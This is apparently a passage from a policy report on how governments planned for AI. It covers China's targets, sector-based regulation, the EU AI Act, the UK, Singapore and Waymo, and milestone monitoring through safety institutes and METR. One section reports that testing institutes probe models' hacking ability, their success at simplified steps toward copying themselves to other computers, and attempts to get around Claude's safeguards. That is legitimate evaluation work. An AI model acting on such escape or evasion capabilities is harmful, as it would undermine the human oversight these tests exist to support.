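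Chinese policy has meanwhile put more emphasis on using AI. In August 2025 the State Council issued its "AI Plus" policy, which aims for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 percent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. AI Plus is also part of the new five-year plan. In December 2026 an industry ministry official said that more than 30 percent of major manufacturers were using AI and that companies had developed over 400 models of humanoid robot (Xinhua, *China's core AI industry tops 1.2 trillion yuan*, 2026). These targets are more suited to planning than those of 2017, because a government can influence adoption through subsidies and its own purchases much more easily than it can schedule a scientific breakthrough. The same official said the ministry would keep pushing for breakthroughs in high-end chips and prepare for brain-inspired intelligence, both of which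 the State Council had sought in 2017.

The 2030 target is not yet due. The assumption that a follower can get close to the leaders has held, and China has done so despite the chip controls. Whether it can overtake them is still open, but the evidence at the end of 2026 suggests it is unlikely to do so in general language models by 2030. The State Council never said how to measure which country is the primary innovation centre, so China could still have a claim to the title if robots, manufacturing and freely available models count for enough.

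## AI as a component of products in existing sectors

China's planners assigned each national champion an application, such as driverless cars or medical imaging. American and European officials considering how to regulate AI similarly expected it to be built into cars, drones, scanners and public services, each with a known use and, usually, a regulator who already understood the risks. If so, a government would not need a general AI law, as long as its transport and medical regulators learned enough about the technology.

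### Existing rules for cars and aircraft

The National Science and Technology Council explained this approach in the White House report of October 2016. Agencies were to weigh the risks that AI removed from a product against those it added. If existing rules covered a risk, officials should first ask whether those rules were adequate or needed adapting. If new requirements would raise costs or delay useful products, officials should look for cheaper requirements that were equally safe. The council reported that most people who answered its public consultation thought broad regulation of AI research or practice inadvisable "at this time" and considered the goals and structure of existing regulation sufficient.

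The council used transport as its case study. The Federal Aviation Administration had just allowed widespread commercial use of drones under 55 pounds, but only by day, up to 400 feet, and within sight of a licensed operator. It planned to relax these limits as evidence of safety accumulated. For cars, the government had published a 15-point safety assessment for manufacturers and a model policy for the states.

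The council expected driverless cars to be difficult. Nobody can describe driving concisely, and a good driver will sometimes cross a double yellow line to avoid a crash. American roads had about one death for every 100 million miles driven, so a driverless car would have to handle many rare situations correctly to match that rate. Machine learning is most dependable in situations that resemble its training data. Carmakers, unlike airlines, also had no common system for reporting near misses. The council wanted agencies to bring in technical experts at a senior level.

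All this follows from treating AI as a set of separate tools. If a program can only read X-rays, its use is known before anyone sells it, and a medical regulator can test it on X-rays. The council's advice began with risks that fall "within the bounds of an existing regulatory regime", and its chapter on regulation had no matching advice for risks outside every existing regime.

The House of Lords committee came to a similar view in April 2018. According to the law firm Cooley (2018), which had given evidence to the inquiry, the committee concluded that "blanket AI-specific regulation would be inappropriate", at least for the time being, and that sector regulators were best placed to judge what their sectors needed. The committee also asked the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, to consider whether existing liability law was adequate.

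Villani organised industrial policy around four sectors. He chose them because each mattered to the public, needed a push from the state and could attract both public bodies and companies. Firms in these sectors would be able to test products in "sandboxes", where the state temporarily relaxed some rules. But France's best-known AI company, Mistral, founded in 2023, makes general language models and belongs to none of these sectors.

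### What a general-purpose model changes

The European Union uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for a model that can do a wide range of tasks and be built into many companies' products. Large language models are the main example. The developer can't test such a model for its intended use, because customers will find thousands of uses, many of them after release.

One model can also serve many sectors. Suppose a hospital, a bank and a school buy products built on the same model, which tends to invent references when it doesn't know an answer. Three regulators may each discover the fault in the product they examine, but none of them can easily make the developer correct the model or disclose how it was trained. If the developer replaces the model, all three products change, and the regulators' earlier test results may not apply to the new versions.

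Some risks arise before there is any product. A thief could copy a model from its developer's computers during testing, which would be dangerous if the model were good at breaking into networks. Other risks come from people outside any regulated sector, such as a criminal who asks a chatbot for help with an attack.

### How the EU added rules for models

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021. Unlike the American approach, the proposal covered nearly the whole economy in one law, but it rested on a similar assumption about the technology. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Artificial intelligence act* (2023) describes the proposal as focused on specific uses of AI systems and the associated risks. The consultancy Management Solutions (2021) noted that a system's intended purpose determined whether it was high-risk, in line with product safety law. A system could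 be high-risk because it was a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, or because it had a sensitive use, such as marking exams or sorting job applications.

A language model has no single intended purpose, so it was hard to place in this scheme. In November 2021, Slovenia was chairing the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate laws, and it circulated a compromise text that proposed to leave such systems out. The text, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the European Union, 2021), specified that selling or using a general-purpose system should not trigger any of the Act's requirements. A company that gave the system a regulated use would have to meet them. This was consistent with the rest of the draft, which attributed AI's risks to its "specific application and use". But Slovenia circulated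 the text 18 months after OpenAI had described GPT-3 and a year before ChatGPT came out.

| Date | Step | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission's proposal | No separate duties |
| November 2021 | Slovenia's compromise text | Explicitly free of duties |
| May 2022 | France's compromise text | Some duties if the system could have high-risk uses |
| December 2022 | Council's agreed position | Similar duties, with details to follow |
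| June 2023 | European Parliament's position | Duties for developers of "foundation models" |
| December 2023 | Political agreement | Duties for all such models, and more for the most capable |
| August 2024 | Act enters into force | |
| August 2025 | First duties on model developers apply | |
| August 2026 | Commission can enforce them | |

The correction had started before ChatGPT was released, although ChatGPT gets much of the credit for it. National governments agreed their position six days after the release, too soon for ChatGPT to have had much influence. It probably had more influence on the European Parliament, which went further the following June.

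The argument for regulating uses came back late in the negotiations. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for models, arguing that the risks lay in applications and not in the technology itself. They preferred codes of conduct. They also had companies to protect, including Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha, so their position wasn't only about where risks come from. The final Act nevertheless imposed duties on the developers of all general-purpose models, which have applied since 2 August 2025, according to Cooley. Developers must:

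- keep technical documentation on the model
- give companies that build on it the information they need
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the material they trained it on

Freely available open models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Developers of models with systemic risk, whether open or not, must also test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

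The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. This departed from the 2021 proposal because the test depends on how a model was made rather than on its intended use. Training GPT-3 took about one-thirtieth of the threshold, while training the largest Llama 3.1 model took four times the threshold.

Computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do, though. The model underlying DeepSeek-R1 used 37 billion connections for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six calculations per connection per token, its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, a third of the threshold. Yet R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 in mathematics. The Commission can also classify a model as posing systemic risk for other reasons, such as its number of users.

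The European Commission's AI Office has had full powers to investigate and enforce since 2 August 2026, as the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL (2026) told its members. It can demand information, evaluate models and have developers fined up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

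### The 2026 amendment

The Commission proposed changes to the Act in November 2025, and they took effect on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). The amended law gives more power to the AI Office in some cases and to sector authorities in others.

Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the AI Office alone supervises AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model. An example is a chatbot that runs on its owner's model. If an unrelated company builds a product on that model, national authorities supervise the product. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions that apply even when one company makes both: AI in regulated products, certain high-risk uses, and systems for the police, border control, courts and some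 financial institutions.

Lawmakers chose "a sectoral approach" for machinery. Most of the AI Act will no longer apply directly to AI in industrial machines, and the Commission must write equivalent safety requirements into machinery law by August 2028. The Act already treated cars and aircraft in much the same way.

The amendment also postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Those for sensitive uses now start on 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and the Council cited the lack of technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The duties on general-purpose models, which were not in the 2021 proposal, therefore took effect more than two years before the use-based rules central to that proposal are due to start. The delay shows how much preparation regulating by use needs when one law covers so many uses, though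 it is not evidence that the approach is a mistake.

### Britain's partial change of mind

In Britain, a House of Lords committee revisited the 2018 report in December 2020, half a year after GPT-3. It still thought that cross-sector rules couldn't address the challenges of AI, and that sector regulators were better placed to find gaps in the law. The government's white paper of March 2023 took the same approach. It gave existing regulators five principles to apply, including safety and fairness, and proposed no new regulator or law.

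The term "sector regulators" is slightly misleading, because some of these regulators, such as Britain's data protection and competition authorities, already cover most of the economy. In evidence published by UK Parliament, Florian Ostmann of the Alan Turing Institute described the white paper's choice as one between existing regulators and a new body, not between sector-specific and cross-sector regulation. But no existing regulator of either type had the job of testing a model before its release.

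Ministers soon turned to the most capable models, often called frontier models. In April 2023 they announced £100 million for a frontier model task force, which became a government testing institute, and in November they held an international summit on the models' risks. By comparison, they offered regulators £10 million in February 2024 to improve their AI skills.

That month the Lords Communications and Digital Committee, a different committee from the one that reported in 2018, published an inquiry into language models. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2024) reported that the committee called for mandatory safety tests for "high-risk high-impact models", which the 2018 committee had not proposed. But it kept the sector approach, asking for more resources for sector regulators, and criticised the government for focusing too narrowly on high-stakes safety at the expense of issues such as copyright.

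In July 2024, a new British government promised to seek legislation on the developers of the most powerful models. Its later statements were less definite. Parallel Parliament's *AI* (2025) records an April exchange in the Lords in which a minister remained committed to AI legislation but said that existing regulators already covered most AI systems "at the point of use". According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the government was preparing a consultation in July that would help the country deal with AI security risks. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025) shows that in November a minister responded to a request for a cross-sector bill by telling peers that Britain already regulated AI according to its context.

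Chris Holmes, a Conservative peer who has campaigned for such a bill, argued in February 2026 that successive governments had left the work to regulators who lacked the capacity, expertise and perhaps the incentives to do it (Holmes (2026)). Peers debated the question again in June (Westminster Brief). By then, what Britain worried about and tested had changed far more than its law.

Parliament has been more willing to legislate for a single sector. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which resulted from a review by the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission, makes a company, rather than the person in the driver's seat, responsible for how a self-driving car drives.

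### Singapore rewrites its strategy

Singapore's first national AI strategy, in November 2019, centred on five projects: freight planning, municipal services, chronic disease prediction, personalised education and border clearance. Each had a known use and a public agency responsible for it.

In December 2023 the government replaced its first strategy. Malay Mail (2023) listed ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E among the breakthroughs since then. In an explanation reproduced by the OECD, the government said it made the change because AI had become more powerful and accessible, and because generative models raised new worries, including how little anyone understood about how language models work. The new strategy described one of its main changes as a move from projects to systems, meaning the computing power, skills and research that all sectors share.

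*From Strategy to Synergy* (Tony Blair Institute, 2023) called Singapore's old strategy largely successful. Singapore rewrote it because the technology had changed, which makes it a clearer test of the old assumption than a country that was disappointed with its results.

Singapore committed S$70 million over two years to research on language models suited to South-East Asia, because most existing models came from Western countries and many people felt that they reflected different cultures and values (Tech Wire Asia's *Singapore’s AI strategy 2.0 explained*). This new programme had no obvious place in a list of sector projects. The government also offers companies Project Moonshot, a free toolkit for testing language models and the applications built on them (Smart Nation Singapore's *National AI Strategy*).

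Sectors are still useful for getting people to adopt AI. Tech Edition's *Singapore updates national AI strategy with sector missions and stronger governance* (2026) reports that when Singapore updated the strategy again in May 2026, it put more emphasis on "missions" for particular sectors. But the technology in those sectors has changed. The Government of Singapore gives the example of the internet company Sea, whose own models now support product search, advertising and customer service, which would normally have needed separate systems in 2019.

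### Waymo and the case for sector regulators

Driverless cars, the National Science and Technology Council's main example in 2016, still fit its approach well. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that on 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars entered a closed construction area on Highway 101, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. It also reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles changed Waymo's permit on 11 November to keep its driverless cars off freeways.

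The department called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). Waymo replied that there had been no injuries or collisions. To return, it must show that its cars can recognise and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) explains that Waymo can meanwhile carry passengers on ordinary streets and test on freeways with a specialist in the car.

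Two other agencies regulate the service, and all three are much older than driverless cars. Waymo had filed a recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car regulator. The filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), describes six occasions in April when Waymo's cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix, five of them on one day. In August, the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved the company's updated plan for passenger safety.

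A general AI regulator would probably have added little here. The problem involved road signs, closures and police traffic control, and the remedy was to withdraw permission for one kind of road. But the existing system didn't catch it early. Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May because of construction zones, and its fixes before resuming them weren't enough. The department's authority also ends at the state line, so the pause in Phoenix, Miami and Austin was Waymo's own decision. The council's warning about rare situations has held up well, since a human driver would rarely mistake a closed freeway for an open one.

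Waymo's software is unusually easy to regulate by sector because it only drives cars, and the same company develops it and operates the cars. AI in medical scanners is similarly easy to regulate this way. By mid-2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had listed more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, most of them for reading images.

Even with a general-purpose model, the harm often depends on the use. An invented reference in a school essay is embarrassing, while an invented dose in a hospital letter could kill someone. A medical regulator is much better placed than a model developer to decide how many such errors are acceptable, but it can't judge whether the same model would help somebody attack a power grid.

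The assumption that AI would arrive as a component of products in existing sectors held for cars and scanners, but not for the general-purpose models that became the most widely used form of AI. California now regulates both kinds of AI. In September 2025, 14 months before the freeway order, it passed a law requiring the developers of the largest models to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state.

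## Official plans to watch for milestones

In October 2016, the National Science and Technology Council proposed that officials watch for milestones, achievements that experts name in advance as signs that AI has reached a new level. The council thought general AI was decades away, but it proposed this safeguard because long-range technology forecasts had a poor record and its own might be wrong. It also wanted companies to keep the government informed voluntarily, whereas California's 2025 law requires the largest AI developers to tell the state some of what they know.

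Three of the White House report's recommendations set out how this would work:

- Recommendation 10 gave the job to the council's Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence. The subcommittee would report regularly to senior officials, update its list of milestones as expert opinion changed, and consider reporting to the public.
- Recommendation 11 asked the government to monitor AI in other countries, again with special attention to milestones.
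- Recommendation 12 asked companies to keep the government updated on their progress, "including the likelihood of milestones being reached soon".

The subcommittee was well placed to do this. It was formed in May 2016 and had members from 20 departments and agencies, including the CIA and the National Security Agency, and from seven White House offices. The council also suggested repeating expert surveys often, running prediction markets, and following trends in papers and patents.

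These plans assumed that there would be visible warning signs before general AI arrived. Barack Obama assumed the same in his *Wired* interview. In the extract that MIRI published, he saw "some prudence in thinking about benchmarks" that would show general intelligence was on the horizon. Such a plan works only if lesser achievements come before general AI, officials hear about them, and somebody treats them as a warning. The council considered how to choose milestones and worried about whether news of them would get out, but it didn't say what the government should do when AI reached one.

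### Three answers from researchers

At the 2016 workshops and meetings, officials asked researchers how they could tell that general AI was getting closer. Some researchers expected narrow systems to broaden gradually until one could handle many loosely defined tasks. The council's example was a robot as capable as a person at the full range of routine housecleaning. Others expected a single method to take over applications that had previously needed several methods. A third group pointed to specific technical problems, above all transfer learning, which means using what a system learned on one task to do or learn another. For example, a model trained to translate English into Spanish might quickly learn to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian.

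The council attached no tests to these milestones, so the dates below are partly a matter of judgement.

| Milestone | Reached | System |
|---|---|---|
| Using one kind of translation to learn another | 2016 | Google's multilingual translation network |
| One method for applications that had needed several | 2018 for language, 2022 more widely | BERT, then DeepMind's Gato |
| Going from translation to poetry in another language | About 2023 | GPT-4 |
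| A housecleaning robot as capable as a person | Not yet | |

Work on transfer between languages was under way before the council reported. In April 2016 Barret Zoph and colleagues described training a network to translate French into English, then reusing it to improve translation from Uzbek, Hausa, Turkish and Urdu, for which they had far fewer examples. In November, a month after the White House report, Google researchers described a single network that handled many language pairs. A version trained only on Portuguese to English and English to Spanish could translate Portuguese directly into Spanish, though noticeably worse than a network trained on that pair.

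This transfer was modest, since every task was still translation. GPT-3 went much further in 2020 by learning many kinds of task from its prompt. In 2023 OpenAI translated a large multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge into 26 other languages. GPT-4 scored 85.5 percent in English and 82.7 percent in Russian, so most of its knowledge was usable in either language.

It's harder to say when AI could write poetry in Russian, because that depends on how good the poems have to be. In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery reported that non-expert readers could tell ChatGPT's English poems from those of famous poets only 46.6 percent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Chatbots of that period were weaker at rhyme and metre in Russian. But the council only wanted a model to learn the new task much faster because of what it already knew, and GPT-4 could attempt a Russian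 poem without further training.

The single-method milestone is easier to date. In 2016 engineers typically used one network design for photographs and another for speech and text, and added a search program for board games. In October 2018, BERT, a single network, set records on 11 language tests after a little extra training for each. Its design, the transformer, had spread to image recognition by late 2020. In May 2022 DeepMind described Gato, a single transformer that could play Atari games, caption pictures, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. Gato was mediocre at many of these tasks, and many driverless cars still combine learned networks with maps and hand-written rules, but the milestone only required one method to cover more than before.

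The researchers who advised the White House chose some good warning signs. Several appeared in publicly available papers well before ChatGPT.

### The household robot

The housecleaning milestone has turned out to be much harder. *π0.5* (2025), a paper from Physical Intelligence, which builds such robots, gives the company's explanation. Robots can already dance and perform acrobatics, but every home has different objects in different places, and a robot must work out how to do even a simple job in a new setting.

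Figure AI, a Californian company, tested this in September 2026 with its Helix 2.5 model. Its humanoid robots went into 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area that had not been used in their training. They had to put toys in a basket, fold towels and put them away, and make a bed. *Ce robot a fait le ménage dans des dizaines de maison* (Bernard, 2026) reports that they completed 237 of 420 attempts, or about 56 percent.

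The marking was strict. A robot had to put away all of the 13 to 15 toys to get any credit, and it failed if a person had to step in for safety, according to 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a Chinese news report on the test. But the robots had already learned these three chores elsewhere, and only the homes and objects were new. If each chore has a 56 percent chance of success and failures are unrelated, a robot would complete all three in a given home only about 18 percent of the time (0.56³). None of the three involves washing, scrubbing or vacuuming, so the test covered only a small part of housecleaning.

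Figure trained a second model with the same design on the same examples of the three chores, but without first training it on Index, a huge collection of data on human behaviour. That model succeeded 9 percent of the time. The gain from 9 to 56 percent is transfer learning of the kind the council hoped for, applied to movement instead of language. Figure hopes Index will do for robots what text from the web did for language models. 华尔街见闻 reports that Index grows by about 35 minutes of human experience every second, equivalent to recording 2,100 people at once.

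Other companies are bringing robots into homes. *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) described a wheeled robot from GigaAI that served bread and reheated chicken in under eight minutes in a model flat in Wuhan. The first 100 had entered household testing by June. In October, *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) reported that a San Francisco company was betting on humanoids for a home-cleaning service. Home robots have clearly improved since 2023, but none comes close to a person across the full range of routine cleaning.

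An official who used the robot as the main warning sign of general AI would still have been waiting for it in December 2026, when language models were already doing long office tasks. The robot was an odd choice for an early warning, since White House economists concluded two months later that automation would probably reach drivers before housecleaners. A list of milestones is more useful if it includes some that are likely to come early, and the council did not say in what order it expected its milestones to arrive.

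### After January 2017

The subcommittee continued under the new administration, but its work changed. In 2018 the White House set up a Select Committee on AI, made up of the government's most senior research officials, and the subcommittee became its "operations and implementation arm". The Select Committee's listed duties were to advise on research priorities, oversee the combined AI budget, and help agencies work with each other and with companies and universities. They did not include watching for milestones.

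In September 2019, US agencies reported their non-defence spending on AI research according to that year's research plan for the first time. In November, the White House issued a progress report on the research they had funded since 2016. By then, the government had better records of its AI spending than of AI's capabilities.

The subcommittee does not appear to have published a milestone report or an updated list of milestones. It may have briefed officials privately, which is all that Recommendation 10 strictly required. Any such briefings had little visible effect on the 2019 plan, which did not mention GPT-2.

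In 2018 Congress created another body, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, led by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. Its interim report of November 2019 came closest to carrying out Recommendation 11, because it treated competition with China as a central problem, but it was mainly about how the United States should respond through research funding, military use, recruitment, protecting technology and working with allies. The commission also couldn't have kept a regular watch, because it was temporary and closed in 2021.

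The most regular public monitoring came from outside government, in Stanford University's AI Index. Stanford began publishing it in 2017 as an offshoot of a hundred-year study of AI that the council had mentioned with approval.

### The testing institutes

Governments took up the task again in 2023. That November, Britain turned its frontier model task force into the AI Safety Institute, and the United States announced its own AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and in June the Trump administration renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

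These institutes mostly look for dangerous abilities rather than signs of general AI. In late 2024 they jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, and then OpenAI's o1. They measured how much the models could help with biological research that someone might misuse, and how well they could break into computers, write software and do AI research. They also tried to get around Claude's safeguards.

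Repeating such tests on each new model shows a trend. The British institute reported in December 2025 that the best models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, compared with about a tenth in early 2024. It also tests models on simplified versions of the steps they would need to copy themselves to other computers, and the success rate rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025. CAISI's public comparisons of Chinese and American models carry out Recommendation 11 about nine years after it was made.

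Organisations outside government do much of the measuring. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, works with the British institute, belongs to a NIST consortium and gives technical help to the European AI Office. To calculate its best-known measure, the time horizon, METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 it put the best model's time horizon at roughly an hour and found that the figure had been doubling about every seven months for six years. At that rate, it would reach eight hours, a full working day, by December 2026. Leading models now often finish tasks longer than eight hours.

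Unlike a milestone, a trend like this can show that a capability is near before AI reaches it. But the trend becomes harder to keep up to date as models improve, because METR needs longer tasks and has to pay experts to spend days on them. Nobody can yet reliably relate test scores to real-world abilities, and METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) lists understanding that relationship better as one of its aims.

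Another weakness is that the British and American institutes have generally relied on companies' agreement to test their models, an arrangement much like the one described in Recommendation 12. In September 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee invited Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to give evidence on AI security. Its possible questions include whether companies should decide for themselves if a model needs independent testing, or whether the law should require it before release (*Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026).

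### What METR saw at Anthropic

In 2016 most basic AI research came from academics and from company laboratories that published their findings. The National Science and Technology Council warned that if competition made the laboratories more secretive, "monitoring of progress may become more difficult, and public concern may increase". In 2023 OpenAI withheld the size of GPT-4, which fitted the first part of the warning. Public concern has also grown, though secrecy is probably only a small part of the reason. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 percent in 2021 to about 50 percent in 2025.

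A more revealing case came in November 2026, because this time an independent organisation, METR, had access to internal information. It assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of Claude. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that from 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal measurements of how training was going, and interviews with researchers. METR neither requested nor received access to the models themselves.

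Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa reports that METR would not have been surprised by a true speedup as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. Part of the evidence was an index that combines scores from many tests. Progress on the index had sped up by a factor of about 1.9, but other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9.

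METR estimated, again with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounted for roughly 80 percent of the speed-up by October. Staff gave a far higher figure for their own work, saying in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. The two figures are compatible because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a long training run, and many experiments produce nothing useful.

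Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose where a redaction affected its findings. But Brinsa quotes METR as saying that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

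Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions but accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. In 2020 he was one of the researchers who published the scaling laws, which helped every developer plan larger models. His change of position reflects how much the field has changed.

Anthropic's reason is a serious one, because publishing the missing details could worsen the problem METR was investigating if they helped rivals speed up. But the details are also commercially valuable, and outsiders who can't see them can't tell how much of the secrecy is for safety and how much is for profit.

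Delays in disclosure matter too. In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, which Brinsa quotes, the company thought it "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its models of 15 July was low. But METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public learned of this on 5 November, nearly four months after 15 July.

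The council's warning about secrecy has proved correct. Its assumption that there would be visible warning can't be tested yet, because general AI as the council defined it hasn't arrived, but the experience so far is discouraging. The language milestones appeared in public papers when few officials were looking for them. By the time governments had set up institutes to look for such signs, companies were keeping some of the best evidence private. The milestones also left out one important sign, AI that speeds up the development of better AI, which the council had discussed in 2016 only as a long-standing speculation.

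Governments could see such evidence without making it public. On 27 November 2026 Liam Byrne, the chair of the Commons committee, asked Anthropic for METR's full report. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied for the company on 4 December. White broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and called the redactions a trade-off the company was still assessing, but refused to supply the missing material. Byrne (2026), under the same title, answered that day that commercial sensitivity was no reason to withhold the evidence from a committee that would keep it confidential, and asked for a copy by 11 December.
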